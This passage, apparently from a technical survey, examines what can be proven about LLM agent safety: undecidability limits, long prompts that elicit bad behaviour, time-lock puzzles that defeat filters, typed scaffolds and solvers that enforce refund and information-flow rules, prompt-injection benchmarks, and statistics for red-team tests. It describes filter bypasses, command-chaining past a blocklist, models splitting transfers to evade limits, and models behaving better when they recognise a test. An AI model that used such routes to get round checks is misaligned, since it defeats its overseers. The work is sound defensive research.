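Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. It is possible to certify one fixed finite system, but not to certify a system across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but a shop only needs a verdict on one assistant with one length limit, and a new verdict after an update. The stronger part of the reply is that there are too many inputs to test. An input of 100,000 tokens, at 17 bits each, has 1.7 million bits, and nobody will ever test $2^{1{,}700{,}000}$ inputs.

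*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows the same divide for agents with tools. If an agent can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will run a dangerous one. Limits on context, stored values and running time make the question decidable, provided the set of dangerous programs is decidable. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time.

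Franco and Gershenson also show that a list of approved tools doesn't provide protection if one of them runs code, because the danger then lies in the data passed to that tool. The refund assistant has no tool that runs code, so their construction doesn't apply unless the shop adds one.

Hard cases seem uncommon among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program. Like a type checker, it can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, but that may leave out some harmless ones.

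A related claim in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is less convincing. Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem to argue that any finite set of guardrails will miss some adversarial prompts. But the unprovable fact in the proof is that no program below a certain length can print the prompt, and blocking a prompt doesn't require any information about the shortest program that prints it.

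### Infinitely many errors, but perhaps rare ones

A guard that is wrong about infinitely many strings may still be wrong very rarely. Amer and colleagues show this for any property and any distribution of outputs. Choose a small probability $\delta$, such as one in a million. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, some finite set of outputs has a total probability greater than $1-\delta$. Let the guard pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. This guard is sound, and it wrongly blocks an output with probability less than $\delta$. For an undecidable property, no general method can produce such a guard from every finite set, but the argument still shows that the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

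A low average over ordinary customers gives little protection against people who look for the guard's mistakes. Suppose one conversation in a thousand comes from someone trying to extract a false statement about refund rights, one attempt in ten gets past the guard, and each success costs the shop $50. The expected loss is then at least half a cent per conversation, or $50,000 over 10 million conversations, however well the guard works on everyone else's conversations.

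### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

The positive-probability argument leaves open whether a customer can make a bad reply likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt will do so. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

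$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny, but it must be above zero. A prompt $s$ changes the balance between the parts. After the prompt, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

so text that the ill-behaved part is much more likely to write makes that part dominate the reply. The theorem assumes that each further sentence drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average. Behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and the ill-behaved part must have an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \eta$, for any margin $\eta > 0$, and its length in sentences is

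$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

If $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$ and $\beta = 5$, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for the Llama family of open models, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. Each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148, so the odds are even after four sentences and 148 to 1 after five. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula also gives five sentences after rounding up. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller would add fewer than two sentences.

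A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps only by making the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. Sampling $n$ replies and choosing the best adds $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences to the formula for the length of the attacker's prompt. Greedy and top-p sampling don't prevent the attack either, because the prompt moves the model's whole distribution towards the ill-behaved part.

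Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. They could not extract a real ill-behaved part, so they trained a copy on statements showing a bad trait and used the copy to generate prompts. Their fitted curve put the turning point at about three sentences, close to what they observed, and a system prompt delayed it by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before training on human ratings. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

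The theorem's assumptions may not hold for current models. They require part of the model's distribution to keep behaving badly after every prompt. The existence of such a part doesn't follow from the fact that any distribution can be split in two, or from the fact that the softmax gives every bad sentence some probability. A model that reliably refuses after hostile text of any length has no such part, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Where the assumptions do hold, the result is much worse for a developer than the positive-probability argument, because it rules out a useful per-input guarantee. A rate guarantee can still hold if ordinary customers almost never write prompts that elicit the bad behavior.

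### Filters that would take too long

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* with time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. They construct a model that has enough time to open a message hidden in an innocent-looking prompt. If time-lock puzzles are secure, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish that prompt from a harmless one. A similar construction defeats output filters, even ones that run longer than the model, when determining whether an output is harmful takes a very long computation.

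Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no efficient method of filtering works for every model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The result for prompts also applies only if the filter is weaker than the model. A shop could run a filter as large as its assistant, at roughly twice the cost, but it would then need a reason to trust the filter more than the assistant. The result for outputs doesn't affect property A, because adding up refunds takes almost no time.

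### What more computing power would change

Faster computers would help with some of these obstacles and not with others.

| Result | Kind of limit | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply has positive probability | Rules out perfection only | Any failure rate above zero |
| Rice's theorem, and the theorems of Amer and colleagues for undecidable properties | Logical: no computer could overcome it | Checks on decidable properties or bounded systems, and sound checks with false alarms |
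| Bounded agents in Franco and Gershenson | Computational, in the worst case | Quick checks of particular agents |
| Hidden messages in Ball and colleagues | Computational, if the cryptography is secure | Filters for other models, and for properties that are easy to check |
| Long prompts in Wolf and colleagues | Depends on the model having a persistent ill-behaved part | Rate guarantees, and limits on prompt length |

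None of the five limits applies to property A if a monitor enforces it, but the shop has to accept some failure rate above zero for property B.

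## Scaffolds that enforce a rule on every run

A scaffold can enforce property A, no refund above $100 without approval, even if the model is hostile. The model only produces text, and no money moves until the scaffold turns that text into an action. If the scaffold checks every proposed action and carries out only those that follow the rule, a proof about the scaffold covers every run, whatever the model writes. This is the argument for $\mathrm{Comp}'$, with the model in place of the unverified compiler.

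Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make this argument for the worst case, a model that is cleverer than its overseers, knows the rules and tries to break them. Let $s_k$ be the state of the system after $k$ proposals. For the shop, this is the record of payments and approvals. When the model proposes an action $a$, the scaffold works out the state $\delta(s_k, a)$ that would result, and then

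$$s_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \delta(s_k, a) & \text{if } \delta(s_k, a) \text{ meets the rule} \\ s_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the first state meets the rule, so does every later one, because each step either leads to a state that the scaffold has checked or leaves the state unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on where the action $a$ came from, so it gives a universal guarantee, one that holds for all inputs $u$ and all random choices $r$. It assumes that every action goes through the check, that the model cannot alter the rules, and that the formal description of an action matches what the action does.

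### Agents that write typed programs

A developer can satisfy the first assumption by giving the model only a few fixed tools, but then the agent can't compute with what it finds. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent compute by having it write programs in Haskell, a strictly typed language.

Their example is an agent that searches for papers and writes a file of references. Every entry must come from DBLP, a public database of computer-science papers. An agent that can run any code could skip the database and write an invented entry straight to the file. Fixed tools would prevent this if the only tool that could write to the file fetched an entry from DBLP and appended it in one step. But to find the earliest paper on a topic, a user would then have to rely on the model to read the entries one by one, even though a short program could sort them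 by date.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, gives the agent three functions: `dblpSearch` finds papers, `dblpFetchBib` fetches a bibliography entry, and `appendToBibFile` adds an entry to the bibliography file. Fetched entries have the type `Trusted Bib`. `appendToBibFile` accepts only this type, and the agent's own code cannot create or alter values of it. A second type, `BibIO`, is for programs that affect the outside world only through these three functions. Haskell records such effects in a program's type, so a program that calls the standard `writeFile` function anywhere has the type `IO` and cannot be used where `BibIO` is required.

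A request goes through four steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, the list of functions and the required type, here `BibIO`.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The type checker examines the program. If the program fails, the scaffold sends the error message back and the model tries again. Nothing has run yet, so a rejected program does no harm.
4. If the program passes, the scaffold runs it.

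An agent often needs to see a result before it decides what to do next, so an ELBA program can call the model again and pass on what it has found. This second call is inside a `BibIO` program, so whatever the model writes next must also have the type `BibIO`. A program can set a stricter type for such a call but not a looser one. Haskell, like Rust, has ways to bypass its checks, but a compiler setting called Safe Haskell forbids them in the agent's code.

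### The soundness theorem

A trace is the sequence of tool calls with visible effects that a program makes in one run. Zhou and colleagues call $P$ a type system property for type $t$ if, for every program $e$ in the language,

$$\vdash e : t \;\Rightarrow\; P(\mathrm{traces}(e))$$

The traces of any program of type $t$ satisfy $P$. The theorem is that every such property still holds after we add language model calls to the host language. This extends the host language's type soundness to agents and needs no new analysis of the model.

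The proof treats the model as an arbitrary computable function from prompts to programs. A programmer could in principle write any such function in Haskell, so we can replace each call to the model with ordinary code that computes the same function, type-checks the result and runs it. The returned program may contain further calls, which we replace in the same way, and a limit on how deeply calls can nest ensures that this process ends. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and traces as the original, so $P$ holds for the original too.

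Zhou and colleagues treat the model as a function, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt. They leave out the randomness of sampling because they consider it irrelevant to the properties they study. This seems right for a rule that each run must meet on its own. The argument works for any function, so it also works for the answers a random model gave in that run, provided repeated prompts are numbered to tell them apart. Secrecy is harder because it involves comparing runs.

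### Results and costs

The bibliography agent wrote 925 citations for 100 topics, and none had the wrong authors, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with web search made such mistakes in 19 of 1,002 citations. The scaffold guarantees only that each entry came from DBLP, so a paper on the wrong topic would pass if DBLP lists it.

Zhou and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. They paired 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace with five attacks, for 105 combinations. Four recent models resisted the attack in all 105 even without a policy, so the standard test could not show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a successful injection. Whenever a call to the model included text with the attack's marker, the scaffold deleted the real task and left only the attacker's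 text as the prompt. The table gives the results of 735 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Attacks stopped without policies | Attacks stopped with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

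The benchmark counted 29 of the runs in the perfect score as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no breach of their policies, which allow an agent to open an address if doing so cannot leak data.

The policies also stopped much legitimate work. Without any attack, the models completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks when ELBA had no policies and only 8 to 10 when it had them. They completed even fewer, 4 to 6, with CaMeL, an earlier design in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and a second model reads that text but cannot use tools. The type checker caused little trouble, since models repeatedly failed to write an acceptable program in only 0.26% of runs.

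### Rules about the order of actions

A shop may want its assistant to identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that translates such rules into logic:

$$\forall t\;\big(\text{call } t \text{ reads order } o \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{call } t' \text{ identified the owner of } o\big)$$

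When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether the run can still meet all the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to propose another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record meets the rules before an allowed call, it still meets them afterwards. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it", because Agent-C cannot make the model close the file. It can only end the run with an error, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover runs that end this way.

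The Agent-C scaffold was tested on simulated customer service for a shop. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, followed the shop's policy in 93% of ordinary tasks but completed the forbidden request in 5 of 17 hostile scenarios. In one case it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the system prompt required the original payment method or a gift card. With Agent-C, it followed the policy every time, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 77% to 80%. Some of that rise may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for completing a task in a way that breaks the policy.

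### Restricting the tokens

A scaffold with access to the model's token probabilities can constrain a tool call as the model generates it. In grammar-restricted decoding, a grammar defines which calls are well formed. At each step, the scaffold works out which tokens could continue a well-formed call, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and samples from the rest. The set of allowed tokens depends only on the grammar and the call so far, unlike in top-p sampling, where it depends on the model's scores and therefore on the customer's message. Every finished call is therefore well formed, for every input and every random draw.

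A grammar could limit the amount in a refund call to whole numbers from 1 to 100, but it would still allow three refunds of $60 because it has no access to the running total. Agent-C combines a grammar with its solver for this reason. When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C can backtrack to an earlier point in the call, whereas a simpler version has to prompt the model again from the start. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, backtracking reduced the number of output tokens by as much as 54%. Commercial providers do not reveal the full token probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from their models. The guarantee that calls follow the rules is the same either way, because Agent-C checks each call before it runs.

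### Tracking what influenced what

Prompt injection calls for rules about what may influence an action, such as a rule that text from a stranger's web page must not affect who gets paid. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". Anything computed from an untrusted value is also labelled untrusted, including any reply a model writes after reading untrusted text. A payment function can then refuse a recipient labelled untrusted.

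Their main theorem concerns two inputs that differ only in ways that a given observer is not allowed to see. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of what the observer sees for the two inputs, and let $d$ be the probability that a run ends without a result. Then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{d(\mu)+d(\nu)}{2}$$

If 1% of runs on one input and 3% on the other end without a result, the differences in the probabilities of what the observer might see add up to at most four percentage points. The two distributions total 99% and 97%, so no single probability differs by more than three points. If every run finishes, the distributions are identical. The theorem allows for the model's randomness and for agents that write and run their own code. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant, both to check the theorem and to write the program that calls the model, so the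 theorem is about the program that actually runs.

They found leaks in CaMeL that show why such a proof is useful. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it in a step that depends on a secret, but a program can also leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. In a simplified version of their example, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false if the customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, so a later line can email its value to an attacker, who learns that the balance is high.

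*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves much less about what an agent does. It presents a typed language for describing how agents fit together, with proofs checked in Coq. A well-typed agent never gets stuck except at an explicit check, and a loop with a step limit ends if every model call and tool call ends. But the type of a model call is text in, text out, so a true reply and a misleading one have the same type. The theorems also assume temperature 0. For 20 steps at one cent per call, Liu gives a maximum cost of 20 cents in one place and 40 cents in another, because the second figure counts both a model call and a tool call in every step.

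### Property A as a program

The shop could give its assistant four functions, in the style of ELBA:

```
lookUpOrder :: OrderId -> ShopIO Order
payOut      :: OrderId -> Cents -> ShopIO Result
askEmployee :: OrderId -> Cents -> ShopIO ()
reply       :: String -> ShopIO ()
```

The assistant's programs must have the type `ShopIO ()`, so `payOut` is the only way they can reach the shop's money. Credits, discount codes and account changes that are worth money have to go through it as well. For each order $o$, the scaffold stores the total paid so far, $t(o)$, and a limit, $a(o)$, which is $100 until an employee approves more. `payOut` does the following:

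1. It locks the order's record so that no other conversation can change it.
2. It refuses if the amount is zero or negative, or if $t(o)$ plus the amount exceeds $a(o)$.
3. Otherwise it records the new total, sends the payment once and releases the lock.

The rule is that $t(o) \le a(o)$ for every order, where $t(o)$ is the total paid out and $a(o)$ is the amount approved. It holds at the start, when $t(o)$ is zero. `payOut` raises $t(o)$ only after checking that the new total is within $a(o)$, and an approval only raises $a(o)$. No other function changes either number, so the rule holds after any sequence of calls. A customer who asks for $60 three times gets one payment, even if the requests come in three separate conversations.

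Without the check for negative amounts, a "refund" of −$500 would lower the total and allow a large payment later. Because the scaffold records the total before sending the money, a crash between the two steps leaves the total too high, which may cost a customer money but won't cost the shop any.

The lock prevents a failure that Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, illustrates with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. If one spends $45,000 and the other spends $60,000 at the same moment, each payment is within the budget, but the total is $105,000. Sterling uses a single program that reads the whole state and decides on every proposal in turn. Kamath and colleagues instead assume that no other process changes the data while Agent-C checks a call, which would not hold in a busy shop.

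An approval also has to come from an employee. Agent-C's tests include a tool that records a user's approval, but the agent calls this tool, so a mistaken or hostile model could record an approval that nobody gave. In the shop's design, `askEmployee` only sends a request, and the limit changes when an employee confirms the request on a separate screen. That screen should take the amount and the order history from the database rather than from the assistant's summary, which could mislead the employee.

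The proof of property A depends on `payOut`, so the shop doesn't strictly need a type checker for it. An assistant that could only call fixed tools would be just as safe. The type checker becomes useful when the assistant writes programs, because it ensures that they can access the money only through `payOut`.

### Why property B resists this treatment

`reply` accepts any string, so the type checker will pass a program that tells a customer with a broken kettle that the shop only offers store credit. The shop could try to enforce property B, never misleading a customer about their rights, by making `reply` require a type called `NotMisleading`. It would then need a function that gives text this type only when the text isn't misleading, which is the exact guard the shop doesn't have. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues doesn't cover property B, because it applies to rules that a language enforces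 and no language enforces this one.

The shop could copy the bibliography agent by controlling where the text comes from. Its lawyers could write a set of statements about returns, and the scaffold could refuse to send anything else. Every sentence a customer read would then come from a lawyer, but the assistant could still send the statement about unwanted goods to a customer whose goods are faulty. The scaffold could instead look up the statement by the reason for the return, but if the model works out that reason from the customer's message, it can get that wrong too. If customers pick the reason from a menu, the shop no longer needs the model.

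Labels have the same limitation, because they track where information came from, not whether it is true. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent was allowed to endorse data from the file, which means relabelling it as trusted. Without that permission the attack fails, but the agent also can't do the task even when nobody has tampered with the file, so someone or something has to judge whether the request is genuine.

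### When the rule misses the intention

Soundness means that the scaffold enforces the rule as written. Sterling excludes badly specified rules from the guarantee, since the system will enforce those too. Kamath and colleagues' refund rule may be badly specified. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card on the customer's account, but the formal version accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card, a customer could have the money sent to someone else's gift card.

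Models can help write the rules, but an expert still has to compare the rules with the policy. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the written policy into formal rules, and with Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results matched those of the handwritten rules. But they tested one policy on one set of ordinary tasks, which would not reveal a gap that only a dishonest customer would look for.

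Translating an action into logic can also go wrong. Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that agents must formalise their intentions "losslessly", but their proof assumes this has been done, and they acknowledge that doing it for open-ended language is an unsolved problem. Their workaround is to ignore any proof the model offers and build the formula from the action's own parameters. A refund call for $5,000 is then treated as $5,000, however the model describes it.

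Wu and colleagues use the solver to check whether an action is consistent with the rules, but this check can also let violations through. Suppose the rule is "at most $100, or approved", and the approval field for a $5,000 refund is missing. The solver can fill in "approved", find no contradiction and let the refund through. Wu and colleagues avoid this by tying the solver's variables to values from the running system, which works as long as no value is missing. It is safer to check whether the action could break the rules, given the values the system has, and to block it if so.

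### Actions outside the check

Zhou and colleagues describe a fault reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, a coding agent that checks commands against a list of forbidden ones. When the agent joined several commands into one line, it checked only the first. An agent can also get round such a list by starting an interpreter for another programming language and using it to read a forbidden file. ELBA addresses these problems by putting the agent's code and the surrounding scaffold in one typed language, so that the same types apply to both.

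That is hard in practice because developers spread an agent's behaviour over several places. Liu's tool looks for missing parts in agents' configuration files. Of 50 sampled errors that it reported, 23 were false alarms, mostly because the part was in the accompanying Python code instead. CaMeL's second leak was also in code outside the tracked part, in an ordinary loop that restarts a blocked program. Each restart can reveal one more bit of a secret. Garby and colleagues therefore wrote their agent's retry loop in LLMbda itself.

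The shop's most obvious unchecked channel is the conversation. The assistant can't pay out $500, but it can write "I have refunded $500", because `payOut` doesn't control what the assistant writes. The scaffold could add a receipt from the payment record to each reply, so that the customer at least sees the true amount.

### Harmful combinations and lost usefulness

A limit on each order does not stop a customer from claiming $100 on each of fifty orders. The shop could add a limit per customer, then one per delivery address, and so on. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models tried to split large transfers into small ones, and a check on running totals stopped every attempt. The paper presents these few constructed scenarios as illustrations. A scaffold can only stop combinations of actions that its rules describe, although labels can cover a broad class at once. For example, an agent may read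 a secret and may send emails, but it may not send an email that depends on the secret.

Each added rule also blocks some legitimate tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs without its policies and 18 with them. Their own agent completed 36 with its checks always on, partly because it could endorse untrusted data, meaning treat it as trusted. To limit the risk, the agent decides what to endorse while planning, before it reads any untrusted text. With another model, removing endorsement reduced the agent's score from 36 to 30.

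Zhou and colleagues suggest using strict checks to decide which actions need a person's approval. Actions that pass can go ahead, and a person reviews the rest, including the false alarms. If one in fifty of the shop's 10 million conversations needed a minute of an employee's time, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees.

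## What a clean test says about the failure rate

For property B, never misleading a customer about their rights, the shop can get at best a rate guarantee, and only from tests. Suppose it picks 3,000 conversations at random from the mix it expects in use, and experts read every reply and find nothing misleading. An assistant that rarely fails would often pass the same test, so the shop needs to know which failure rates a clean test rules out.

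Let $p$ be the failure rate. If the $n$ conversations are independent, all of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that gives a clean test at least a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 misleading conversations in 10 million. A single failure among the 3,000 would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

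The bound holds with 95% confidence, meaning that an assistant with a failure rate above 0.1% would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

### From a rate to a year of conversations

For each failure rate $p$, the table shows the chance of at least one failure in the shop's 10 million conversations a year and the number of clean tests required by the rule of three. The chance comes from the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^N$, with $N$ set to 10 million.

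| Failure rate | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Practically certain | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 300 million |

To have a 95% chance of a year without a failure, the shop would need a failure rate of about 1 in 195 million conversations. Showing that with clean tests would take about 580 million conversations, as many as the shop handles in 58 years.

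The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The paper's footnote gives this chance as 1 because it uses the approximation $1-(1-p)^n \approx np$, which is accurate only when $np$ is small.

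### How far a clean test should change an opinion

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring safety in use from a test. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent real use, and good results must extend beyond the particular wordings tested. A model that has only learned to refuse certain phrasings fails the last condition. The rule of three addresses only the size of the test. Using it without checking the other two conditions is justified only when the test conversations are fresh random draws from real use.

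To measure the evidence in a clean test, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Let $p_u$ be a worrying failure rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

is the factor by which a clean test changes the odds of the worrying rate. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the worrying one a probability of 43%. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take 4,602 clean prompts.

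How much evidence the shop needs depends on what each mistake would cost it. If releasing a bad assistant would cost a hundred times as much as delaying a good one, the shop should wait until the odds that the assistant is bad fall to 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 9,204 clean conversations if the worrying failure rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Small benchmarks give stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one failure still cuts them by a factor of about 7, because 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average at the worrying rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate.

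If a developer can afford at most $N_{\max}$ trials and wants a clean test to multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, the lowest worrying rate that the test can handle is roughly

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

where $r = p_s/p_u$. With 100,000 trials, $r = 0.5$ and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 72,000. At that rate the shop would mislead about 140 customers a year. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

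The limit of 100,000 assumes a certain budget. A shop that used one model to play the customer and another to grade the replies might afford a million test conversations, which would lower the boundary tenfold. The result would then depend on the grader's accuracy across all of them.

### Better tests instead of more tests

Kaur's formula also applies when testers try to make the assistant fail. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign of attempts succeeds against an assistant with the weakness, and $q_0$ the chance against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign divides the odds that the assistant has the weakness by nine. Testers using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results for the same reduction if an assistant with the weakness failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable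 one on 0.05%.

Suppose the testers are so persistent that they succeed against an acceptable assistant 85% of the time. Five failed campaigns then provide less evidence than one did before, although $q_1$ is still 0.9. A developer who publishes only $q_1$ leaves out the success rate against an acceptable assistant, which readers need to interpret a failed campaign. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

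To measure $q_1$, the shop could deliberately build a bad assistant, for example by instructing it to deny refunds on faulty goods, and see how often the testers catch it. This rate would be too high if the real assistant behaved better whenever it recognised a test. A campaign that finds nothing suggests only that the assistant lacks the weakness the testers looked for. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary customers whom the assistant will mislead.

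### What counts as one trial

Suppose the 3,000 clean conversations came from 120 scripted customers, with 25 runs of each script. Runs of the same script tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 3,000 separate customers would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per script and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the design effect is 3.4, so the test is worth about 880 independent conversations and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. (Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends a model of the dependence itself for a formal interval.) If every script either always fails or never does, the repeats add nothing. The shop has run 120 trials, and the bound is 2.5%.

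The best test for a rate guarantee runs each message once and uses as many different messages as possible. When the shop draws a new message $u$ from the distribution $D$ and samples one reply, the trial fails with probability $\mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}[p(u)]$. This is the rate that the guarantee bounds, however much $p(u)$ varies between messages.

The failure rate can vary enormously with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the chance of a harmful reply to every version. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700 when the request was paraphrased with nearly the same meaning. A million clean replies to the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk from the paraphrase.

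Repeated sampling is the right method for questions about a single input. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

Published results sometimes leave unclear what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled replies to each. Four prompts produced a reply that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Users receive individual replies, so the rate per reply matters too, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. A similar problem arises when testers adapt each message to the last reply, because a hundred such messages make up one campaign and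 therefore count as one trial.

### Certificates over a written distribution

A developer can make the trials independent by generating them with a program. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. The programmer describes possible situations as a graph of things, such as a drug or a road barrier, and the relations between them. Each run picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the reply to a judge. After $n$ runs, Lumos computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures.

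For the shop, a program could generate customers by picking a product, a fault, a date of purchase and a tone of voice. The certificate would then cover exactly that mix of customers.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that read images on simulated driving scenes, with 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. Asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL 7B answered correctly in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. They call this a critical safety failure, which seems too strong, because the correct answer was always yes and the model's mistake was to decline a turn it could have made. Llava 1.5 7B made a more dangerous mistake. Asked whether the car needed to stop, it was right in only 19% to 30% of scenes in clear weather, and in one scene it described the road as clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

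The intervals are valid only if no run affects another and nothing changes during the test. The tools and the judge must keep no memory between runs, so a model used as the judge needs a new session for each run. If the provider updates that model halfway through the test, the trials no longer share one failure rate.

A certificate for one set of sampling settings is also a poor guide to other settings. In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues put random jailbreak instructions before a prompt that asked for a private email address, then used BEAVER to bound the total probability of the acceptable replies to each prompt. For Qwen3 4B, the average chance of keeping the address private was between 52% and 76%. When they instead sampled one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which exclude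 some of the replies that BEAVER counts.

### Mistakes by the grader

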